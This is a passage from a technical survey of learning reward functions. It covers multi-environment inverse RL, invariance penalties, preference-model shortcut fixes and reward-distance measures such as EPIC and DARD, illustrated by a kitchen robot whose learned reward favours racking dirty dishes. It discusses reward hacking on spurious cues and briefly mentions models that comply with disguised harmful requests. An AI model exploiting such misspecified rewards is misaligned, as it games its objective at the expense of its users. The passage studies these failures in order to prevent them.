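Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was 35, the required value, for every pair. They also tested a grid of 100 cells in which the agent moved to a random neighboring cell 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other. The true reward included penalties of 30 for moving right, 20 for moving down and 10 for moving left. A state-only reward could not represent these penalties, but the two experts together determined them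 up to a constant.

These calculations used the exact dynamics and the exact probability of every action in every state, so they confirm the theorem but don't show that the reward can be learned from recordings. Like the theorems behind AIRL, they also assume the dish rack problem doesn't arise, since an exact policy covers every state.

### When the demonstrators differ

The equations assume that both experts have the same reward and temperature. Suppose the person in the second building prefers room B and presses left 71% of the time to get there. Solving the equations now gives p = 0 and a reward of 0.9 for pressing left, so two people with opposite preferences look like one person who likes the left button. The same result follows if one person wants A in both buildings but keeps pressing left out of habit.

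A smaller mismatch can also change behavior. If the expert takes more care in the second building, with a temperature of 0.5, it presses right 86% of the time. Someone who assumes a temperature of 1 in both buildings gets p = 1.5 and a penalty of 0.45 for pressing left. In a third building, where pressing left leads to A 60% of the time and pressing right 40%, the learned reward favors right even though the true reward favors left.

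The equations don't contradict each other in any of these cases, so the developers get no warning. With more than two actions, there are more equations than unknowns, so some mismatches would produce contradictions.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow their model exactly. They show that the rank condition also holds for other kinds of randomness, but not for experts who always take the best action, because such experts never reveal how much better it is than the alternatives. They also suggest observing a single expert whose environment changes over time, as in financial markets. It is then more plausible that the reward stays the same across environments, but the expert still has to adapt fully to each change.

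### Background cues that the agent cannot affect

Rolland and colleagues prove that if the environments contain an exogenous variable, no number of experts can determine the reward up to a single constant. An exogenous variable is a part of the state that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

Suppose a timer switches a lamp in the kitchen on and off, and a learned reward adds a bonus b whenever the lamp is on. Every policy collects the same expected bonus, so no expert would act differently because of it. If the lamp stays on with probability p_on and stays off with probability p_off, the bonus is a case of potential shaping with values u that satisfy

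u_on − γ[p_on u_on + (1 − p_on) u_off] = b

u_off − γ[p_off u_off + (1 − p_off) u_on] = 0.

These equations have a solution for any probabilities and any discount factor below 1. A different timer in another kitchen would change u but not b, so the bonus would fit the experts in both kitchens.

When the reward includes a bonus for a background cue such as lighting, a policy trained on it behaves correctly wherever the robot can't control the lamp. But in a kitchen with a switch within reach, the robot may leave the dishes and turn on the lamp. The bonus also distorts comparisons between recordings, since a failure with the lamp on can score higher than a success with it off. The drying rack differs from lighting because the robot's actions determine where the dishes go, so demonstrations can in principle show that the rack has no value in itself.

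The reward cannot be fully identified here, so Rolland and colleagues ask when every reward that fits the observed experts also gives the optimal policy in a given new environment. This holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. They tested the condition on a grid with wind, where the agent sees the wind's direction but cannot change it. Each expert faced different probabilities for the four directions. With four experts, the learned reward was still wrong, but it gave the optimal policy for new wind probabilities. Adding more experts did not improve the result.

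In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest, the exogenous variable was productivity. Two experts gave a rank of 552, far below the required 799, yet their rewards transferred to an environment where the random shocks to productivity were at least 15 times as large. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the two experts were enough to determine the reward exactly. None of these three features depends on productivity alone, so choosing them had already ruled out a reward term that depends only on productivity.

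### Why the rank condition is not enough with finite data

The rank condition is either met or not, but demonstrations give only estimates of the experts' policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a pair of environments can perform even when it meets the condition.

Their example also has two rooms and two buttons, and the expert again gets a reward of 1 in one room, A. In the first environment, the next room is B with probability 75% whatever the expert does. In the second, the probability is 25%, except that one button in room B raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But because β is small, the buttons hardly affect which room comes next, so the experts press them almost at random and would do nearly the same under the opposite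 reward, which penalizes being in A. With β = 0.01, the expert in room B presses the button that makes B more likely about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the opposite one. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of recorded choices.

In a new environment, the special button keeps the agent in B, while the other leads to A for good. A policy trained on the opposite reward stays in B on about 96% of steps. Averaged over the two starting rooms, it loses 4.81 of a possible 16.2 in true return, including the bonus for randomness. (The formula printed for this environment has the wrong room in it, but the reported loss matches the version described here.)

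Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace exact recovery with a tolerance. A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every dynamics in the set, its optimal policy loses at most ε of the true return. To measure how much two environments differ, they compare the shaping terms that each leaves undetermined. These terms form subspaces, like lines or planes through the origin, and the principal angles between subspaces generalize the angle between two lines. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second-smallest angle, θ₂, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. It is about 84° for the two buildings with swapped buttons and about 0.4° for the example with β = 0.01.

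Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The theorem then guarantees that the reward is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

The constant σ measures how much an error in the reward must show up in the experts' behavior, and η limits the loss an error can cause in a new environment. Geometrically, each expert confines the true reward to a narrow band around the learned reward and its shaped versions. The true reward must lie where the two bands cross, and this region gets longer as the angle between the bands gets smaller. With η and σ held fixed, the bound for the 0.4° example is more than 40,000 times as large as the bound for the swapped buttons.

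A reward learned from a single expert can also transfer, up to some error, if the new dynamics are close to the old ones, meaning that the largest principal angle between them is small. To learn a reward that works in every environment, developers need two training environments whose dynamics are far apart.

The theorem assumes that experts give every action some probability and that every policy visits every state with some minimum frequency. Starting some attempts in every state is one way to meet the second condition. For the kitchen robot, some attempts would start with a dirty dish already on the rack, and those recordings would help separate washing from racking even in one kitchen. The constants in the bound can also be very large. With the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ the temperature. For R = 1, τ = 1 and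 γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. The bound is worst-case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how far it can be improved.

The experts must all share one reward, but they need not be exactly optimal. Their suboptimality adds an error to ε̂ that more demonstrations can't reduce, and the formula magnifies this error along with the rest of ε̂.

In their experiment, two simulated experts moved around a 36-cell grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. The researchers varied the wind's strength and collected between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each. They then tested the learned reward with a south wind and in a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before. Stronger winds made the two training environments differ more, and the reward transferred better to both tests, especially the one with changed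 actions. But the method needed many demonstrations for such a small grid.

### Choosing where to request demonstrations

If demonstrations are expensive but environments are easy to change, developers can choose the environments that would reveal most. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a fixed list of environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Their method first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the weights. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment with the largest information gain,

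g(P) = max over u of (uᵀH_P u) / (uᵀH u),

where u is a direction in which the weights could change. H_P measures how strongly the expert's behavior under dynamics P would respond to such a change, and H is the sum of these measures over the demonstrations collected so far. An environment therefore has a high gain if it would reveal something about the reward that the earlier ones barely tested. The method computes H_P from the current estimate of the reward, which is why it needs the warm-up phase. (The experiments used a related score based on determinants.)

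After n rounds with m demonstrations each, the guarantee limits the loss in the worst environment on the list to roughly d·d*/(nm), ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of independent directions that the environments can reveal and d* is a similar number that also accounts for noise in the demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up, whereas the corresponding bound for cycling through the list in all n rounds grows with the number of environments. The guarantee assumes that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that m is not too large.

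For an environment outside the list, the bound has an extra term for anything that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, it would apply to a kitchen with a lamp switch if every kitchen on the list had a timer.

Villin and colleagues tested the method on lists of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of list, one in which all the environments differed from each other about equally and one in which some were similar and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

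| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments mattered far more than how the method chose among them when the environments were equally different. Active choice helped most with the uneven lists of environments, where cycling through the list collects many demonstrations in near-duplicates. Learning a reward in only one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions.

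The largest saving was in a set of 100 random mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The guarantee does not cover this version. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations, with the warm-up taking a third of the budget. Villin and colleagues think the warm-up is longer than necessary, but the right length depends on the unknown reward.

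All these demonstrations came from simulated experts that shared one reward and had a known temperature. If a real expert departs from this model, the guarantee gains an error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. The method's choice of mazes could make this worse, because it often requested demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the simulated expert wandered at random, which showed that the cells it could reach were all worth the same. A person might search along the wall nearest a goal, or give up and stand still, and the method would treat either as a preference for the cells the person occupied.

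## Invariance penalties on learned rewards

Rolland and colleagues' method needs demonstrators who share a goal but act in environments with different dynamics. Differences between data sources can also reveal a spurious cue when the dynamics stay the same, because the cue may predict people's labels well in one source and poorly in another. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a general training method, IRM, which other researchers have since applied to rewards.

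### Labels from two kitchens

Suppose people in two kitchens compare pairs of recordings. In each pair, one dish is clean and the other dirty, and one dish is on the rack and the other in the sink. People make mistakes, so they choose the clean dish in only 80% of comparisons in both kitchens. They choose the dish on the rack 95% of the time in the first kitchen and 75% of the time in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best weight for a single feature is the log-odds that people choose the dish with that feature.

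| Feature | First kitchen | Second kitchen | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80%, weight 1.39 | 80%, weight 1.39 | 80%, weight 1.39 |
| On the rack | 95%, weight 2.94 | 75%, weight 1.10 | 85%, weight 1.73 |

If both kitchens supply the same number of comparisons and the two features err independently, ordinary training on the pooled data gives a reward of 1.39 for cleaning a dish and 1.73 for putting it on the rack, so a dirty dish on the rack scores higher than a clean one in the sink.

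IRM looks for a representation Φ, a function of the inputs, such that a single predictor w on top of Φ minimizes the loss in every environment. A representation that keeps only cleanliness meets this condition, because its best weight is 1.39 in both kitchens. One that keeps only the rack does not, because its best weight is 2.94 in one kitchen and 1.10 in the other.

Checking this condition exactly means solving a separate training problem in every environment for each candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore let Φ produce the final score, multiply it by a dummy weight w fixed at 1, and minimize

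Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when making all the scores larger or smaller by the same factor would not improve the fit in that environment. For a reward of 1.73 for racking alone, the derivative is −0.17 in the first kitchen, where a larger weight would fit better, and 0.17 in the second, where a smaller one would. The squares add up to 0.06. A reward of 1.39 for cleaning alone has no penalty, but its total loss is 0.16 higher, so it beats the racking reward only if λ is above about 2.6. Even then, the best reward under any finite λ keeps some weight on the rack. For small weights, the penalty grows with the square of the weight, while the loss falls in proportion to the weight itself.

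If the dish on the rack wins 85% of comparisons in both kitchens, the best weight on the rack cue is 1.73 in both, so IRM keeps the cue, just as ordinary training does. IRM can also reject the intended feature. If people in the second kitchen label more carefully and the clean dish wins 90% of comparisons there, the best weight on cleanliness rises to 2.20 in that kitchen, and cleanliness fails the criterion because its best weight is no longer the same in both.

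Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains for the worst case, solves only part of the problem. In its simplest form, it minimizes the highest loss across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the losses. In the example, all the weight goes to the second kitchen, and the reward becomes 1.39 for cleaning and 1.10 for racking. A clean dish in the sink now gets a higher reward than a dirty one on the rack, but a robot can still get 44% of the maximum reward by racking dirty dishes.

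Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. They gave each image a binary label based on its digit, flipped 25% of the labels, and colored each digit red or green. The color matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given only grayscale images.

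### Penalizing a reward learned from demonstrations

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply the penalty to inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose several experts reach the same goal by different routes, and most of the demonstrations come from experts who prefer the left-hand route. If developers pool the demonstrations, the learned reward may favor being on the left. Ovinnikov and colleagues instead keep the demonstrations in separate groups, called settings. Settings can differ in their dynamics, their starting points or the experts' preferences, and the paper focuses on preferences. It assumes that all the experts perform the real task nearly optimally.

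Their version of AIRL adds the penalty to the discriminator's loss. The penalty is the squared derivative of each setting's classification loss with respect to a dummy weight on the discriminator's output.

For small environments, where exact calculation is possible, the penalty for setting e reduces to

‖average features in setting e − average features under the model‖².

If one group always goes left and another always goes right, no model can match both groups' averages for "went left", so every model incurs a penalty for that feature. All groups reach the goal, so a model that also reaches it incurs no penalty for "reached the goal".

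The first test used a grid where the agent travelled from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of experts took different paths, and one group supplied most of the trajectories. (The text gives 40, 10 and 1 trajectories, the figure caption 400, 25 and 3.) Without the penalty, the learned reward overfitted the demonstrated paths. With it, the reward reflected all three paths. This comparison was visual, and the appendix leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. It gives the penalty's gradient as 2‖ρ_E − ρ‖²φ, where φ is the feature value of each state and ρ_E and ρ are the experts' and the model's frequencies of visiting each state. The derivation treats a vector as a single number, so the formula shrinks the features of all states by the same proportion, whether or not the groups differ there. If the experiment used this formula, it tested shrinkage more than invariance.

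The larger experiments used five simulated walking and running robots. For each one, Ovinnikov and colleagues collected ten demonstrations, learned a reward from them, changed the robot's physics, and trained a new policy from scratch on that reward. They compared the invariance penalty with no penalty and with a smoothness penalty, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. The table gives the average true return of policies trained on AIRL rewards after a change in body mass.

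| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

They repeated this with changes to joint range, motor range and friction, and with two other adversarial methods, including GAIL. In 58 of the 60 combinations of robot, method and change, the invariance penalty did better than no penalty, and in 55 it had the highest average of the three. The penalty had made no significant difference during the original training, before the physics changed.

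It is less clear whether removing spurious cues produced the benefit. Smoothness alone accounts for most of the gain on Walker2d, Hopper and Half Cheetah, which suggests that the unpenalized discriminator's main problem there was more basic than reliance on spurious cues. Nobody planted a cue in these tasks or identified one afterwards. The demonstrations came from trained policies whose actions received random noise 30% of the time, not from experts with different preferences, so any division of the ten recordings into settings would be close to a random split.

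The comparison also gave the invariance penalty an advantage, because Ovinnikov and colleagues could choose from four nonzero strengths for it and only two for the smoothness penalty. They chose the strengths separately for each robot and plotted the best-performing ones. They describe this tuning as the method's main limitation. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the strongest penalty (λ = 100) considerably improved performance under altered gravity, wind and turbulence.

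### How many settings, and how different

Each new environment can rule out some combinations of cues, so the number of environments required depends on how many ways the cues can vary. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove this for a linear model with unlimited data. If the cues have d independent dimensions, IRM recovers the intended predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its solution relies on the cues, and a predictor that uses only the cues can have a lower training loss than the intended one.

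For nonlinear models, it is possible to construct a predictor that nearly minimizes the penalized objective and behaves almost exactly like the intended one on the training data. In environments far enough from the training environments, it behaves like a predictor trained without the penalty, and if the correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. This is a serious problem for rewards because optimization drives policies away from the training data, as it did with the spinning Reacher arm.

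The practical penalty can fail even with unlimited environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with squared loss in which the intended feature is right 90% of the time, while the cue is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. A predictor that mixes the feature and the cue has zero penalty and a lower training loss than the intended predictor. When the cue is right only 10% of the time, the mixed predictor's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the intended predictor. The penalty measures only whether rescaling all the scores together would reduce the loss, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others.

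This failure doesn't occur in the two kitchens. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the only rewards with zero penalty in both are 1.39 for cleaning alone and a constant reward. But the same calculation shows that the failure, oddly, requires a very reliable intended feature. If the clean dish won more than about 92% of comparisons, a mixed reward would also have zero penalty, and its loss would be lower.

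Limited data can also make a stable feature look unstable. With 100 comparisons per kitchen, the estimated weight for cleanliness has a standard error of about 0.25 in each kitchen, so the estimates can differ even if the true weight is the same. Kamath and colleagues call IRM extremely fragile to sampling.

The way developers divide their data matters as much as the amount they have. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that random subsets of one dataset add no diversity, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable one. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training on text classifiers, using environments they constructed. In most of their setups, the cue agreed with the label in 70% of one training set, 90% of the other and none of the test set. On the test sets, IRM beat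 ordinary training by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of dataset and type of cue. On data like the training data, it did worse than ordinary training by 2.2 to 11.7 points, so developers who chose by ordinary validation accuracy would have rejected it every time.

The classifiers' inputs had 768 dimensions, but two environments were enough here, probably because the experiment varied only one cue. Natural divisions of data have worked less well. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when the researchers built them to differ in a known bias. Building environments this way requires knowing the cue in advance, which IRM was meant to make unnecessary.

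When a reward is learned from demonstrations, the experts must differ in incidental habits but share the same goals. If they all prefer the left-hand route, the penalty does not discourage a reward for being on the left. If they disagree about the task itself, for example because some value speed and others value not breaking dishes, the penalty discourages rewarding either goal and keeps only what the experts share.

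### Penalties for preference-based rewards

Preference datasets rarely come with labeled environments. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, make this objection to both IRM and DRO. Their method, PRISM, starts from a list of suspected cues, such as length and tone, and measures each one with a simple rule or a language model. It changes the Bradley-Terry loss for a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to

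−log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋) − λ₁K) + λ₂C.

K is close to 1 when the two answers are similar in the listed cues and close to 0 when they differ. Similar answers therefore need a larger difference in reward, and the model learns more from pairs in which the cues can't explain the preference. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each cue within a training batch.

Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy on several kinds of unfamiliar preference data and trained policies that rely less on shortcuts. However, C compares answers across different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues found that removing a correlation across prompts after training can strengthen the length bias among answers to the same prompt, and C could have the same effect.

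*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) groups answers into bins by length or another cue and penalizes differences between the bins' distributions of predicted reward. This is stricter than IRM, which allows one environment to contain better answers than another. If long answers are better on average, a reward model has to misjudge some of them to make the distributions equal. Unlike this method, Yang and colleagues' factored representation does not need a list of cues.

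Robust methods allow for errors in the data without naming a cue. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model for the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data, by giving extra weight to the comparisons the model fits worst. In the kitchen example, if the reward depends on the rack, these are the comparisons in which the dish in the sink won. A clean dish won 80% of them, so the extra weight would help. But if the rack and cleanliness always agree, there are no such comparisons to reweight. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) allows for errors only in the preference labels and treats the prompts and answers as reliable. This protects against noisy labelers but doesn't give more weight to rare kinds of answers.

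An invariance penalty can also make good behavior worse. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that refuse a harmful request in plain wording but comply when someone disguises it, and applies the penalty to the policy rather than to a reward model. A common version penalizes the variance of the loss across different wordings of the same request. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions, which a program can check, and 0.5 on open-ended ones, which a less reliable judge scores. The average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.04. If the model gets worse at multiple choice until both losses are 0.5, the average rises to 0.5 but the variance falls to zero, so the average plus the penalty falls if the penalty weight is above 5.

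Wang and colleagues therefore treat the checkable questions as a fixed anchor and penalize only the open-ended loss for differing from it. On safety, moral reasoning and math, they report that accuracy rose by 12.71% across versions of the same familiar question and consistency rose by 33.49% on unfamiliar ones. The method assumes that the two kinds of score are comparable. It treats open-ended answers that score above the anchor as a sign of reward hacking and makes them less likely, even if they score higher because they are better.

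## Measuring the distance between reward functions

Most of the tests so far trained a policy on the learned reward and then measured the policy's true return. Each test requires a full run of reinforcement learning, or several with different random seeds, and a poor result can come from the training rather than the reward, as it did in Half Cheetah. A good result can also mislead. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three.

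Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the learned reward with the true one directly, without training a policy. Their distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), is zero when two rewards differ only by a positive constant factor or by potential shaping, neither of which changes the optimal policy. Subtracting one reward from the other on each transition would count these changes as differences. EPIC is a pseudometric, meaning it behaves like an ordinary distance except that it can be zero between two different objects.

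The comparison needs a true reward, which developers rarely have outside benchmarks. Without one, they can compare several learned rewards, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right. That is doubtful when the training data contain a spurious cue. For example, ten reward models trained on the same kitchen recordings may form a tight cluster because they all reward racking.

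### How EPIC removes shaping, scale and offset

EPIC first converts each reward to a canonical form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S and S′ are independent draws from a chosen distribution over states, A is a draw from a distribution over actions, and E is the average over these draws. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first term. It also adds −Φ(s) to R(s, A, S′), and because the formula subtracts R(s, A, S′), the Φ(s) terms cancel. Shaping adds −γΦ(s′) to γR(s′, A, S′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) in the first term. The potentials of the random states cancel on average because S and S′ have the same distribution.

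EPIC then takes many transitions from a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The Pearson distance between two reward functions is 0 if they are perfectly correlated, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are perfectly negatively correlated. A correlation subtracts each reward's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

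In the kitchen, a dish can be dirty or clean and in the sink or on the rack, which makes four states. The washing reward is 1 whenever the dish is clean after a step, and the racking reward is 1 whenever it is on the rack after a step. A shaped copy of the washing reward uses a potential of 2 on the rack and 0 in the sink, with γ = 0.9, so it adds 1.8 for a step that ends on the rack and subtracts 2 for a step that starts there. The table gives the rewards for steps that start with a dirty dish in the sink.

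| Dish after the step | Washing | Shaped copy | Racking | Canonical washing | Canonical shaped copy | Canonical racking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty, in the sink | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Dirty, on the rack | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean, in the sink | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Clean, on the rack | 1 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shaped copy gives a reward of 1.8 for racking a dirty dish. With all four states equally likely, its average reward is −0.6 for a step from the rack, 1.4 for a step from the sink and 0.4 across all steps. The canonical reward is therefore 1.8 + 0.9 × (−0.6) − 1.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.5, the same as for the washing reward.

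If all transitions have equal weight, the EPIC distance is 0 between the washing reward and its shaped copy, and 0.71 between the washing and racking rewards. If we correlate the original rewards instead of their canonical forms, the shaped copy is 0.57 from the washing reward and 0.43 from the racking reward, so we would mistake it for a racking reward.

The distance between the washing and racking rewards depends on how often they differ in the coverage distribution. Suppose a share m of the transitions are exceptions, half ending with dirty dishes on the rack and half with clean dishes in the sink. The rest are split evenly between clean dishes on the rack and dirty dishes in the sink. The correlation between the two rewards is then 1 − 2m, and the distance is √m. The distance is 0.1 if one transition in a hundred is an exception and 0 if none are.

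### What a small distance guarantees

Let R_A be the true reward and R_B the learned one, with optimal policies π_A and π_B, and let G be the return under R_A. Gleave and colleagues prove that

G(π_A) − G(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that neither policy, at any step, makes a transition more than K times as often as the coverage distribution contains it. The environment's dynamics enter only through K, so one distance gives a bound for every environment whose likely transitions the coverage distribution includes. In a finite environment with equal weights, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions.

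K can be very large when the learned reward tracks a cue. A policy that is optimal for the racking reward may put a dirty dish on the rack every time, but such transitions make up only m/2 of the coverage distribution, so K is at least 2/m. K times the distance √m is then at least 2/√m, which grows as m shrinks. At one exception in a hundred, the distance is 0.1 and the product is at least 20. At one in ten thousand, the distance is 0.01 and the product is at least 200. The guarantee therefore gets weaker as the distance gets smaller. Even at one in a hundred, the bound allows a loss of more than 2,000 in a kitchen where no policy can earn more than 10. This is the same error-regret mismatch that Fluri and colleagues describe, with a distance in place of a test error.

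### Predicting transfer in a maze

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze that Fu and colleagues had used, where the wall moves between training and test. They learned four rewards in the training maze: one by regression on the true reward's values, one from preferences, and two with AIRL, one state-only and one state-action. They computed the distances using only transitions from the training maze, generated by random actions, an expert policy or a mixture of both, and then trained new policies in each maze.

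| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

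The two rewards with small EPIC distances led to good policies in both mazes, and the two with large distances led to bad ones, so EPIC predicted performance even in the maze whose data was not used to compute it. But the four learned rewards fall into two widely separated groups, so they provide little evidence about finer differences. In the test maze, the preference reward led to a better policy than the regression reward despite being farther from the true reward.

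The state-only AIRL reward, which had transferred well for Fu and colleagues, failed here even in the training maze. But the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in that maze. Gleave and colleagues infer that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions those policies made, but not on the ones a new policy makes while it is still learning. The saved discriminators in DARL address the same weakness.

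Other distances were less dependable. One correlates the returns that two rewards give to whole episodes. It works if every episode starts in the same state, but otherwise shaping shifts returns by −Φ(s₀), which varies with the starting state. In a task where a point moves along a line, this measure put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart. Another distance searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, and took 31 hours to produce a set of comparisons that EPIC completed in under two.

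### Transitions that cannot happen

EPIC chooses the next states in its averages independently of the current state, so it needs a reward for moving from any state to any other, and most such moves are impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model's training data contain no impossible moves, so its output for them is arbitrary, and EPIC uses that output to compute the canonical form of the reward for ordinary transitions.

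Their first demonstration used a reward that matched a shaped copy of the true reward on possible transitions and was random noise on impossible ones. In Bouncing Balls, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls, a policy trained on this noisy reward did as well as one trained on the shaped copy, but the noisy reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64.

Wulfe and colleagues' own distance, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to choose the next states:

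C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′. Shaping still cancels, and DARD then computes the Pearson distance, as EPIC does. Only the last term can still involve impossible moves, because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′. Those two states are usually close together, so the move between them is at least nearly possible.

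The table compares the two distances for rewards learned by regression and rewards learned from preferences, with coverage from random actions. It also gives the true return of a policy trained on each reward.

| Task and reward | DARD | EPIC | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
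| Reacher, preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

In Reacher, EPIC rated the reward learned from preferences as closer to the true reward than the one learned by regression, although the preference reward led to a far worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly. To check that impossible transitions caused EPIC's error, Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on randomly paired states, so that its training data included the kind of transitions EPIC uses to compare rewards. In Bouncing Balls, this model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.014, compared with 0.690 for the original regression model.

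DARD is better at ranking rewards than at showing how much a difference matters. In Reacher, the distances of 0.050 and 0.064 are close, but one policy earned 50 points more than the other. Each task also had only two rewards of the kind developers would learn in practice, so the evidence for the ranking is limited.

DARD also works poorly where neighboring states have nearly the same reward, as Wulfe and colleagues found in Gleave's maze. For a reward f(s′) that depends only on the state reached, the DARD formula reduces to f(s′) minus the average of f over the states the agent could have reached from s. If a robot moves a millimeter per step and its reward is the distance to a goal, these differences are tiny, and noise in the reward model can easily exceed them.

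The method also needs a good model of the dynamics. Learned models worked about as well as exact ones in most comparisons. With expert coverage in Reacher, however, the learned model reduced the regression reward's distance from 0.184 to 0.143, because small errors in the predicted states changed the reward considerably. Finally, DARD takes more computation than EPIC. The last term of EPIC's canonical form is the same for every transition, so it needs computing only once, while DARD's must be recomputed for each transition. With 1,000 transitions and 1,000 sampled state-action pairs, EPIC needs on the order of a million reward evaluations and DARD a billion.

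### Large rewards that no policy can change

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, with Gleave among the co-authors, object to EPIC's guarantee itself. A loss of one point matters little if the best and worst policies are 1,000 points apart, and a great deal if they are one point apart. They therefore call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

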